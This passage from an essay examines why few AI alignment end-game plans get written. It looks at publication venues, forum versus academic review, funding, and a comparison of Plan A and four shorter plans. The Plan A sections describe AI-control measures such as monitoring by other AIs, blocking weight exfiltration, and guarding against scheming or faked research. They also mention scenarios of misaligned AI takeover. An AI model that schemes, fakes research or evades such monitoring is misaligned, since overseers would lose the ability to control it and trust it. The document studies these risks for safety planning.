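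They then looked at who had written papers together, among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers in the set. Overall, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one camp, compared with 73.5% of those involving safety researchers and 68.2% of those involving ethics researchers. The overall figure is higher because a collaboration between the camps counts against each camp separately, but only once in the total. For every 100 collaborations between the camps, there would be about 277 within safety and 214 within ethics, so 491 of the 591, or 83.1%, would stay within one camp.

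The camps are probably less distinct than this suggests. The study's keyword count found that 51% of these authors had worked on both subjects, but the percentages fit a calculation with only two groups. The study therefore seems to have sorted the mixed authors into one camp or left them out. Another test found a smaller gap, with 16.9% of safety-ethics pairs connected within five co-authorship links, compared with 21.5% when the researchers assigned the labels at random.

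Roytburg and Miller excluded forum posts and preprints, so their results don't measure the distance between LessWrong and academia. They do show that safety research is well established at academic conferences, with almost 2,900 papers in the safety-only group. But people can publish at the same conferences and still work mostly with their own camp, so an author who got a plan into NeurIPS could not count on reaching people who think differently.

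Arb Research's 2025 review gives a better idea of where alignment work appears. Its team went through every alignment paper on arXiv, every post on the Alignment Forum and a year of Twitter, so someone who followed only conferences would risk missing a good part of the field. But the team says the review mostly captured "legible work on legible problems", despite efforts to include less legible work, and it deliberately left out most work on strategy and policy. Many end-game plans would therefore fall outside it. The review's entry for OpenAI lists no public alignment agenda, only the personal views of Boaz Barak.

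### A forum theory meets a philosophy referee

One well-documented case of forum work going through academic review comes from decision theory, the study of how to choose rationally. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) sets out a theory that many LessWrong users take very seriously.

Their disagreement with most academics is easiest to see in an example. A demon who is very good at predicting people shows you two transparent boxes. One always contains $1,000. The other contains $1 million if she predicted that you would take only that box, and nothing if she predicted that you would take both. You can see that both boxes are full.

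Causal decision theory, the most popular academic theory, recommends taking both boxes, because the money is already there and you will be $1,000 richer. Functional decision theory recommends taking only the million, based on what would have happened if the theory itself had recommended each choice. If it had recommended taking both boxes, the demon would probably have foreseen this and left the second one empty. If her predictions are right 99% of the time, people who always take one box will get $990,000 on average, while people who always take both will get $11,000.

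In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz described refereeing the paper for a philosophy journal. He considered some of the theory's advice insane. For instance, it can require accepting public ruin rather than paying a blackmailer $1, because blackmailers tend to avoid people who refuse to pay. Schwarz thought that was irrelevant once the blackmailer had made the threat.

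He was careful to separate this from his reasons for criticising the paper, since he is rarely convinced by the papers that journals do publish. He expected a paper to make a significant point, write it clearly, relate it to existing work and support it with coherent arguments. He thought this one only made a significant point. Among his complaints were:

- In some places, Yudkowsky and Soares asked what would happen if a person chose an option. In others, they asked what would happen if the theory recommended it. These questions can have different answers.
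- The theory requires people to imagine that a mathematical function gives a result it cannot give. Anything at all follows from a contradiction, so the theory needs a rule for what to conclude in such cases, and the paper had none.
- Whether followers of the theory do better than others depends on how you measure success. Anyone who can already see the million does better by taking both boxes.
- The paper did not mention similar theories by David Gauthier and Justin Fisher.
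- Many of its criticisms of rival theories were unoriginal, superficial or wrong.

Schwarz recommended major revisions and resubmission, but the editors rejected the paper because it still had serious problems after one round of revision. Schwarz blamed the paper's presentation, not its authors' status as outsiders, and noted that leading philosophy journals accept fewer than 5% of submissions.

The case is mildly encouraging for someone who wants to submit a plan, because Schwarz was willing to see a paper published even though he thought its conclusions were wrong. It also shows that forum discussion can miss faults. The theory's supporters on LessWrong knew it well, but the version Schwarz read still had an unclear central definition and didn't mention the most closely related academic work. A plan could have similar faults, such as using "trustworthy" in two senses or overlooking decades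 of work on nuclear safety.

But academic review did not settle the dispute. On LessWrong, *A reaction to Wolfgang Schwarz's On Functional Decision Theory* called some of Schwarz's criticisms unfair or wrong. The philosopher William MacAskill also criticised the theory there in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, and observed that academics had said very little about it in public. A later EA Forum post, *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment*, described the debate as an impasse. Forum readers could dispute Schwarz's referee report only because he posted it on his blog, since he normally keeps such reports private.

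Expert review can also happen without a journal. In 2016, the Open Philanthropy Project, a large funder, had twelve anonymous reviewers, eight of them from outside the organization, assess recent MIRI papers before it decided on a grant. Soares (2016) replied publicly in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews* and called the reviews a very valuable record. A funder could commission the same kind of review for an end-game plan, giving its author expert criticism without the need to fit the plan into eight pages.

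### A plan in conference proceedings

A plan-like document did appear in academic proceedings in 2026. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and two colleagues, was presented at the second conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI). All four work on governance at MIRI.

The proposed agreement would have the United States and China lead a coalition to stop progress toward superintelligence until people can develop it safely, which could take decades. It would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, took roughly four times the upper limit.

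To detect cheating, the coalition would track AI chips from the factory onward. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a widely used AI chip, outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. The coalition would also restrict research that makes training more efficient, because otherwise developers could build more dangerous models without exceeding the limit.

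The paper nearly meets BlueDot's definition of a plan. Its proposal would gain time for alignment research, but the paper doesn't describe the research that has to succeed in that time, so it isn't an end-game alignment plan. The proposal is still as broad as many end-game plans and just as hard to test.

Scher and colleagues handled the length problem by publishing a summary in the proceedings and putting the draft agreement, the immediate steps for each actor and a staged path from today's world in appendices on arXiv. The draft agreement and its commentary alone take up about thirty pages. Readers of the conference version reach the agreement on the fourth page, after an introduction, an overview of AI risks and an account of the strategic situation. Scher and colleagues also say they won't fully defend their view that developers are not on track to solve alignment, and that a full discussion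 of where to set the training limits is out of scope.

Those are two of the first things a sceptic would ask about. A forum author would have room to answer them, but the sceptic might never read the post.

This example shows that a broad plan can pass academic review at a sympathetic conference. It is weak evidence about whether researchers are rewarded for such work, because the authors already worked for a nonprofit that wanted the plan. A doctoral student who published at IASEAI couldn't be sure that a hiring committee would have heard of it.

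### Status and conformity on forums

Some people think other fields should copy the forums. A commenter on *Publish or perish* who had moved from neuroscience to LessWrong argued that experts discuss journal articles in private and blog posts in public, so other readers learn far more from the posts.

But forums have gatekeepers too. An author who wants to join the Alignment Forum has to earn "significant trust" from existing members, for example by posting a lot of good alignment work on LessWrong. According to Transformer, the moderators say that working on alignment professionally is not enough. A professor with an excellent plan but no history on the site would still have to start with LessWrong.

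If most forum voters reject a plan's premise, they may vote it down without reading the steps, and then fewer people will see it. A plan would probably do worse on LessWrong than at a conference if it relies on gradual progress and ordinary engineering, and better if it starts with superintelligence in 2030. An author who wants to please both audiences may avoid the assumptions that people most need to argue about.

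Many safety researchers, funders and lab employees also live near each other, work in the same buildings and date each other. Transformer warns that people in such a small circle can mistake groupthink for truth. It cites researchers who worry that studies of scheming are repeating the mistakes of ape-language research fifty years ago, when scientists read too much into the animals' behaviour because of what they hoped to find. Language researchers have also complained that newcomers to interpretability keep rediscovering existing methods because they don't follow mainstream academic venues. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, one of the largest funders of AI safety, so its criticism doesn't come from a hostile outsider.

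A forum's reputation can also keep established academics from giving a careful plan posted there a fair reading. Krueger has written that some popular but unsupported claims on LessWrong make these academics think its users are overconfident beginners.

### New venues for alignment research

The founders of the Alignment Forum wrote that two decades earlier they might have invested in a conference or a journal, but they expected a forum to provide faster and more thorough peer review.

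Others have since decided that the field needs a journal after all. *An Alignment Journal* announced one for foundational alignment research, which its founders think existing venues serve badly. They plan to pay reviewers, credit them by name and have them write a summary of each paper's contribution. They also criticize conference workshops as expensive to attend, poor at filtering for quality and, because they don't provide formal publications, not much help to a career.

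*The Alignment Journal*, whose parent organisation is Principles of Intelligence, has an ombudsman so that someone without a conflict of interest hears complaints. This is a sensible precaution because the best-qualified reviewer of an alignment plan may be the author's friend, funder or former colleague.

Paid reviewers could spend more time on a long argument than volunteers usually do, and a published summary would show a hiring committee why experts thought the work mattered. But a new journal has no reputation to help its authors. One forum reader had earlier preferred to work through existing institutions for alignment research rather than create a separate journal. A plan for what labs and governments should do may also fall outside "foundational" research.

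Roytburg and Miller suggest instead that conferences such as IASEAI have technical and social scientists review papers together. They note that even IASEAI's call for papers tends to put safety and ethics in separate tracks. A joint panel could assess an end-game plan better than reviewers from one field, since one member could check whether a monitoring method is likely to work and another whether a company would keep using it once it became expensive.

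## Who wrote plans anyway, and what made it possible

Some people have written broad plans without waiting for a suitable venue. The most detailed is "AI 2040: Plan A", which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026 on its own website, with no page limit or referees. Its history shows roughly what such a plan costs and which parts remain hard to write even with funding.

### The people and money behind Plan A

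Six people wrote it: Thomas Larsen (the lead author), Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Romeo Dean, Brendan Halstead and Ryan Greenblatt. Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, used to work on scenario planning at OpenAI. Larsen had done safety research at MIRI and founded an advocacy group, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research. Halstead was not yet established and, according to the project, is still finishing a mathematics degree.

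In 2021 Kokotajlo published a similar forecast, "What 2026 Looks Like", which he had meant to continue to AGI and beyond. When he launched AI 2027 four years later, he admitted in the AI Futures Project's post that he had "chickened out" of the later years. He didn't explain why. The phrase sounds like nerves, though perhaps he thought nobody could forecast that far ahead. By 2025 he had a team to share the work and the criticism.

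He soon had money too. By September 2025, the AI Futures Project (2025) had received $3.05 million from private donors and $1.44 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) gives a higher figure for its contribution, $2,035,000, including a $95,000 early grant and $500,000 to match other people's donations. It was the largest recommendation on the published list, and its stated purpose was just "general support".

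The project had told donors that funding it was "a bet on our team" and not on any specific activity. It listed a playbook for the US government among its likely priorities, with a 50–75% chance of going ahead. Donors therefore knew they might be paying for a plan, but they hadn't commissioned one. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute funds its scientists on similar terms.

The AI Futures Project then spent most of its time for a year on the scenario, according to its *AI 2040* announcement. If all five staff authors did so, that is around four person-years of skilled work. Staff at Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit that runs LessWrong, put in many more months.

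### What Plan A proposes

Larsen and his co-authors tell the plan as a year-by-year story that ends in 2040. In the story, the American government makes only good choices, while everyone else behaves realistically, which includes trying to cheat. Larsen and his co-authors would expect superintelligence in 2030 without these choices.

The plan starts with a deal between the United States and China to regulate AI jointly. Neither trusts the other, so the deal has to hold even if both want to break it. They take control of the supply of new AI chips, track down the existing ones, and move nearly all of them to data centres that both countries' auditors can inspect. *Introducing Plan A* estimates that they would find 98.5% of existing chips, and that a secret project using the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. The two countries would therefore have roughly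 that long to complete the plan.

Kokotajlo summarised the policy as four principles in an interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) published for the 80,000 Hours Podcast:

- Countries buy time by preventing a sudden, runaway acceleration of AI research.
- Companies publish how they train their models and what happens in their research clusters, though customers' conversations stay private.
- Access to AI spreads widely, so that a few executives or one president can't control all the best systems.
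- Progress stays reversible. If the deal collapses, countries destroy the data centres they built under it, because otherwise they would restart the race with perhaps ten or a hundred times more computing power.

In the early 2030s, both countries raise a shared ceiling on AI capabilities at the same rate. They stop raising it in the mid-2030s, when AI is about as capable as the best human experts. By then AI does most of the work in the economy. Only 8% of Americans have jobs in 2036–37, and the government pays everyone a dividend.

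During the pause, safety depends on control. The AIs stay in guarded data centres with connections so slow that copying out their weights would take decades. AIs from other companies and countries watch them and report anything suspicious to people, who can also read the AIs' reasoning. The authors don't think this would hold a superintelligence, so the pause has to begin before one is built.

People then use these AIs for alignment research. The early work aims to produce AIs that do this research honestly instead of faking it. Once people can trust them to do that, the AIs do tens of billions of researcher-years of work. In the best case, they replace today's neural networks with a more mathematical kind of AI whose alignment people can prove. In the story, governments give aligned AIs the final say over things like nuclear weapons around 2040, and superintelligence follows soon after.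 If alignment takes longer, the pause can continue.

### How much of it is about alignment

Plan A is mostly policy. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes it as an arms control deal at the most basic level, and none of Kokotajlo's four principles explains how to align AI. The story has a step for every stage, which is more than most plans offer. But at the decisive step, alignment is left to the AIs, and the account of what they will find is only speculation.

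The technical detail is in a supplement by Greenblatt and Larsen. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, a reader's reorganised summary, repeats their warning that the supplement is "a very rough draft" and that readers should treat it as internal research notes. The supplement deals mainly with a different scenario, called Plan C, in which there is no deal with China and a responsible company has to decide how to use a lead of one to twelve months over its rivals. Greenblatt and Larsen think the most likely outcome is arguably that misaligned AI takes over anyway.

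Their roadmap has four phases. The company prepares until AI roughly triples the pace of its AI research labour. It then treats scheming as a serious danger and gets as much safety work as it can from its models. Once the models could automate both AI development and safety research, the company stops making them more capable and uses most of its lead to make them trustworthy. Finally, it lets the models manage AI development, and its staff no longer need a strategy of their own.

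This handover works only if the AIs can build successors at least as trustworthy as themselves, and preferably more so. Greenblatt calls this the "Basin of Good Deference". Suppose each generation of AI has a 1% chance of producing an untrustworthy successor. Over 50 generations, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. But if the risk starts at 1% and halves with every generation, the total stays below 2%. The company has to be in something like the second situation, and to know that it is. The roadmap's default is to pause as soon as the models are capable enough for a handover, but the summary calls the explanation for stopping there "pretty fuzzy".

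Kokotajlo gives about a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if the world adopts Plan A. He compares this to "playing Russian roulette with everyone", but defends the plan because he thinks every alternative is worse. The authors give Plan A, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening. Overall, Kokotajlo thinks people will not solve alignment in time. His 15% is within the range that Shlegeris regretted sounding relaxed about, but Kokotajlo does not sound relaxed about it.

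### Supporters and critics

*Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects dozens of responses to the plan. Shlegeris called Plan A the best summary of the possible plans for preventing an AI catastrophe. Boaz Barak, who works at OpenAI, disagreed with parts of it but liked its push for transparency and wide access. Soares had never seen a better concrete vision of a positive future, but he doubted that the plan would work as written because he expects people and AIs working together on alignment to settle on wrong answers. He hoped that trying it would produce evidence alarming enough for world leaders to shut down AI development completely, an option called Plan S.

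Hobbhahn first thought the plan was unrealistic because too many unlikely things had to go right. He then decided that the problem was very hard and that this was the best plan available.

A lot of this praise came from a small circle. Greenblatt, whom Mowshowitz also quotes in the plan's favour, co-wrote it and works with Shlegeris at Redwood. Soares and Mowshowitz were among the twelve people who evaluated applications in the Survival and Flourishing Fund round that funded the AI Futures Project. In the same round, the fund recommended more than $1 million each for MIRI and Lightcone.

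The most basic objection was that superintelligence isn't coming soon, so there is no reason to make such large sacrifices. The journalist Timothy B. Lee found Plan A so implausible that he didn't know where to start. The writer Ramez Naam accepted that it was meant to avoid authoritarian rule but thought its proposals would lead there anyway. Maxwell Tabarrok, who writes about economics, asked whether the best plan was still to pause and let researchers figure out what to do. Larsen replied that Plan A first scales quickly to expert-level AI and only then pauses.

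Richard Ngo, a researcher who had helped improve the draft, complained that readers couldn't tell which parts of the story were goals and which were there for realism. That is a good argument against telling a plan as a story, although a supplement separates the two. A reader of the announcement thought that a government that took superintelligence seriously would take over the AI companies, a possibility the scenario left out.

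Others found the plan too mild. One LessWrong reader feared that researchers would discover an algorithm efficient enough to build superintelligence on modest hardware, and so wanted to restrict what AI research gets published. That is almost the opposite of the plan's rule on transparency. In the AI Futures Project's replies, one author said that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge the risks, but conceded that Plan S might be better than Plan A.

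Mowshowitz reads Séb Krier, who works on AGI policy at Google DeepMind, as rejecting the idea of having such a plan and preferring to muddle through. So some people inside frontier labs do believe these plans have little value, and aren't just using that as an excuse.

Few critics wrote about the alignment work itself. Of the ten objections Mowshowitz lists as most common after disbelief in superintelligence, only one is that the plan would fail technically. None of the five points he guessed people would remember is about alignment. People can have an opinion on whether China would sign a treaty without any training in AI, but few can tell whether a handover to AI researchers would be safe.

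The authors don't seem to have suffered much for publishing, though it is too early to be sure. Kokotajlo soon revised parts of his position in public. By late July he thought the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He also discussed on a Lawfare podcast why he had already changed his estimate of the plan's chances.

### Four shorter plans

Sam Bowman, who led a safety research group at Anthropic, published "The Checklist: What Succeeding at AI Safety Will Involve" in September 2024. He divided a lab's goals into three periods: preparation, the time when AI systems can do much of the safety research, and the time after that. Anthropic let him share it, but he stressed that it was his own view and did not commit the company to anything.

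Josh Clymer wrote "Planning for Extreme AI Risks" in January 2025, while he was at Redwood Research. He addressed it to Magma, an imaginary AI developer that wants to behave responsibly, and described three ways Magma's work could end. Its AI could replace its human researchers, the leading developers could agree on a long pause, or Magma could deliberately let its rivals overtake it. Greenblatt and Larsen later included the last option in their roadmap, calling it "self immolation", and expected chief executives to resist it.

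The table sets these two beside Plan A, Hobbhahn's post and Google DeepMind's paper.

| Plan | Authors' employer | Venue and format | Funding | Disclaimer | Main step left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A (2026) | AI Futures Project; Redwood Research for Greenblatt | Own website; a story with over a dozen supplements | Donations for general support | A recommendation, not a prediction; alignment supplement is a rough draft | How AIs solve alignment during the pause |
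| Clymer (2025) | Redwood Research | LessWrong; essay | Salary from a nonprofit | An informal summary of a worldview | What the AI researchers do after replacing people |
| Bowman (2024) | Anthropic | Personal website and forum; list of goals | Salary from a frontier lab | Personal opinion, not a company commitment | How to align systems far beyond human level |
| Hobbhahn (2025) | Apollo Research | LessWrong; sketch | Salary from a nonprofit | Low-effort | What follows the first trusted AI researcher; governments |
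| Google DeepMind (2025) | Google DeepMind | Company paper on arXiv | The company | An approach, with research problems still open | Superintelligence; what the company does if a safety case fails |

### Do plans come from people with little to lose?

If incentives explain why few researchers write plans, most plans should come from people with secure jobs or established names. The table roughly fits this. Salaried people wrote every plan, and no doctoral student or postdoc wrote one alone. Bowman, Hobbhahn and Kokotajlo were each leading a team or an organisation at the time. Plan A had some less established authors, but they wrote it with better-known colleagues, so critics were unlikely to blame Halstead alone if a step failed.

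Five plans are weak evidence, though. Suppose that 80% of the people able to write a plan have a secure job, and that security makes no difference to whether they write one. There would still be about a one-in-three chance (0.8⁵) that all five plans came from people with secure jobs. The sample is also biased, because people notice plans by authors they have heard of. An equally good plan by an unknown student might have gone unnoticed on a forum. And if plans are rare because they are hard to write, we would also expect established researchers, who tend to know more, to write most of them.

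A better comparison would include people who could have written a plan and didn't. A Lightcone staff member who worked on Plan A for months wrote that it wasn't the best plan he had seen, but it was the best that anyone had written up in such detail. If he is right, some people have better ideas than Plan A but haven't written them out in full, as one would expect if the rewards are too small for the effort. But this is one person's opinion, and a plan can easily look better before anyone has tried to fill in its details.

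AI 2027 fits the incentive explanation poorly, because its authors were well rewarded for ambitious work that no conference had accepted. The website had about a million visitors, and Vice President JD Vance read the scenario, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Within six months the project had $4.49 million. AI 2027 was a forecast and not a plan, and one success is weak evidence of what an average author can expect. Still, a young researcher who saw this might reasonably conclude that bold writing can be rewarded.

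Employers seem to have influenced what went into these plans more than whether people wrote them. Bowman, who works at a frontier lab, published a personal checklist with a disclaimer, and Google DeepMind's researchers left out their executives' decisions. The AI Futures Project, which sells no AI, could write that governments should stop every lab at the same level. Commercial caution could explain this difference, although Bowman and the Google DeepMind team may have just written about the part they knew best.

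### Where the plans stop

If plans are scarce because they are too hard to write, different authors should get stuck at the same place, and these authors more or less do. Hobbhahn, Clymer and Bowman all rely on AI at about human level to do the safety research that follows. Google DeepMind's paper stops at about that point too. Plan A, which was written with far more time and money, gets the world safely to about the same level and then leaves alignment to the AIs.

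The authors didn't work independently. Hobbhahn had read Bowman's list, Clymer and Greenblatt worked at the same organisation, and people in this field read the same forums, so they may have copied a popular idea rather than each encountering the same obstacle separately. Some would also deny that handing the problem over leaves any gap.

Fear of embarrassment is a poor explanation for the gap in Plan A, although it could produce such a gap. Plan A includes a supplement on how to divide up space, forecasts an economy that doubles every year, and gives itself a 15% chance of ending in catastrophe. People willing to publish all that would probably have published a detailed solution to alignment if they had one. They labelled the alignment supplement a rough draft, most likely because they didn't know how to finish it.

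The policy steps fit the incentive explanation better. Plan A works out in detail how to count chips, inspect data centres and keep a treaty stable. Most of that required no new science, so somebody could have written it years earlier. The work took a donor-funded team most of a year, and the four shorter plans contain hardly any such detail.

### A contest for better plans

Peter Gebauer's *Contest for Better AGI Safety Plans* (2025) is the best-documented attempt to change the rewards. It proposes the kind of prize Hobbhahn had asked for. Gebauer, who managed research on technical AI governance at a Cambridge fellowship programme, argued that planning is a separate skill that good researchers don't necessarily have. He pointed to the Covid-19 pandemic, when governments had to improvise measures they could have prepared in advance, and to the ELK contest, which produced ideas its organisers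 had missed. Seth Herd was one of his two advisers.

Contestants could submit a whole plan, improve part of an existing one or point out a flaw. Those who submitted a whole plan had to explain how people would overcome the technical and political difficulties of building the first safe and transformative AI, and to name the plan's weak points. On Manifund, Gebauer named Google DeepMind's paper as the most thorough alignment plan to build on.

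Gebauer listed "Senior researchers afraid to submit" among the ways his contest could fail. To reduce the risk to their reputations, he proposed to let people enter anonymously, publish only the finalists' or winners' entries, and make clear that entering didn't commit anyone to a view on when AGI would arrive or how likely doom was. He also worried that authors might hold back good plans until the contest opened, so he wanted to give prizes for recently published plans as well.

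He sketched three budgets for the contest, of about $50,000–75,000, $100,000 and $250,000, with a first prize of $10,000–14,000 in the smallest and $40,000–50,000 in the largest. He planned for about 100 entries, so with the smallest budget's $15,000–25,000 in prizes, the average entry would earn $150–250. If Plan A had won the largest first prize, its six authors would have received about $8,000 each for most of a year's work. A contest on this scale could pay for a good critique or for polishing an existing draft, but not for writing another plan like Plan A.

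Gebauer had raised no money for the contest when he proposed it. He hoped to close submissions in late October and announce the winners a month later, but it is unclear whether anyone funded it or it ever ran. When he shared the proposal on LessWrong, a copy on the EA Forum had only 18 points and no comments, even though the community often complains about the lack of plans.

If nobody funded the contest, that would be evidence about donors, since authors never had the chance to respond. If it ran and attracted few good plans even with anonymous entry, the difficulty explanation would look stronger. Comparing anonymous entries with signed ones would be most informative. If experienced researchers submitted much bolder plans anonymously, that would be strong evidence that fear for their reputations had been holding them back.

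### Collecting plans and their flaws

AI-Plans tries to change the rewards in a different way, by collecting many plans and their weaknesses in one place. This could keep authors from repeating known mistakes and bring some attention to an unknown author's work. AI-Plans has run criticism contests and a "Law-a-Thon" for the same reason.

One LessWrong user looked for information on who had created the site, who moderated it and how it ranked plans, and found none. The team replied that its description of itself was out of date and that it was rebuilding the site. An author would want to know who ranks the plans before submitting one.

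The site's rewards also go mostly to critics. A critic can win a small prize for an afternoon's work, while the author gets a public list of faults. Confident authors may welcome that, but nervous ones have one more reason to keep a draft private. If authors used the criticism to improve their plans, that would suggest the field had lacked useful feedback. If critics kept arriving but new plans didn't, that would confirm that people are willing to judge plans but explain very little about why they don't write them.

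The AI Futures Project's donors paid in advance without requiring a good result, and the project produced a plan. A funder could repeat this on a smaller scale by giving several strong alignment researchers a year's salary to finish the part that Greenblatt and Larsen left as a rough draft. If the researchers produced detailed and different answers, lack of time and money was probably the main obstacle. If they all stopped where the existing plans stop, more money for planning wouldn't help much until someone had learned more about alignment.
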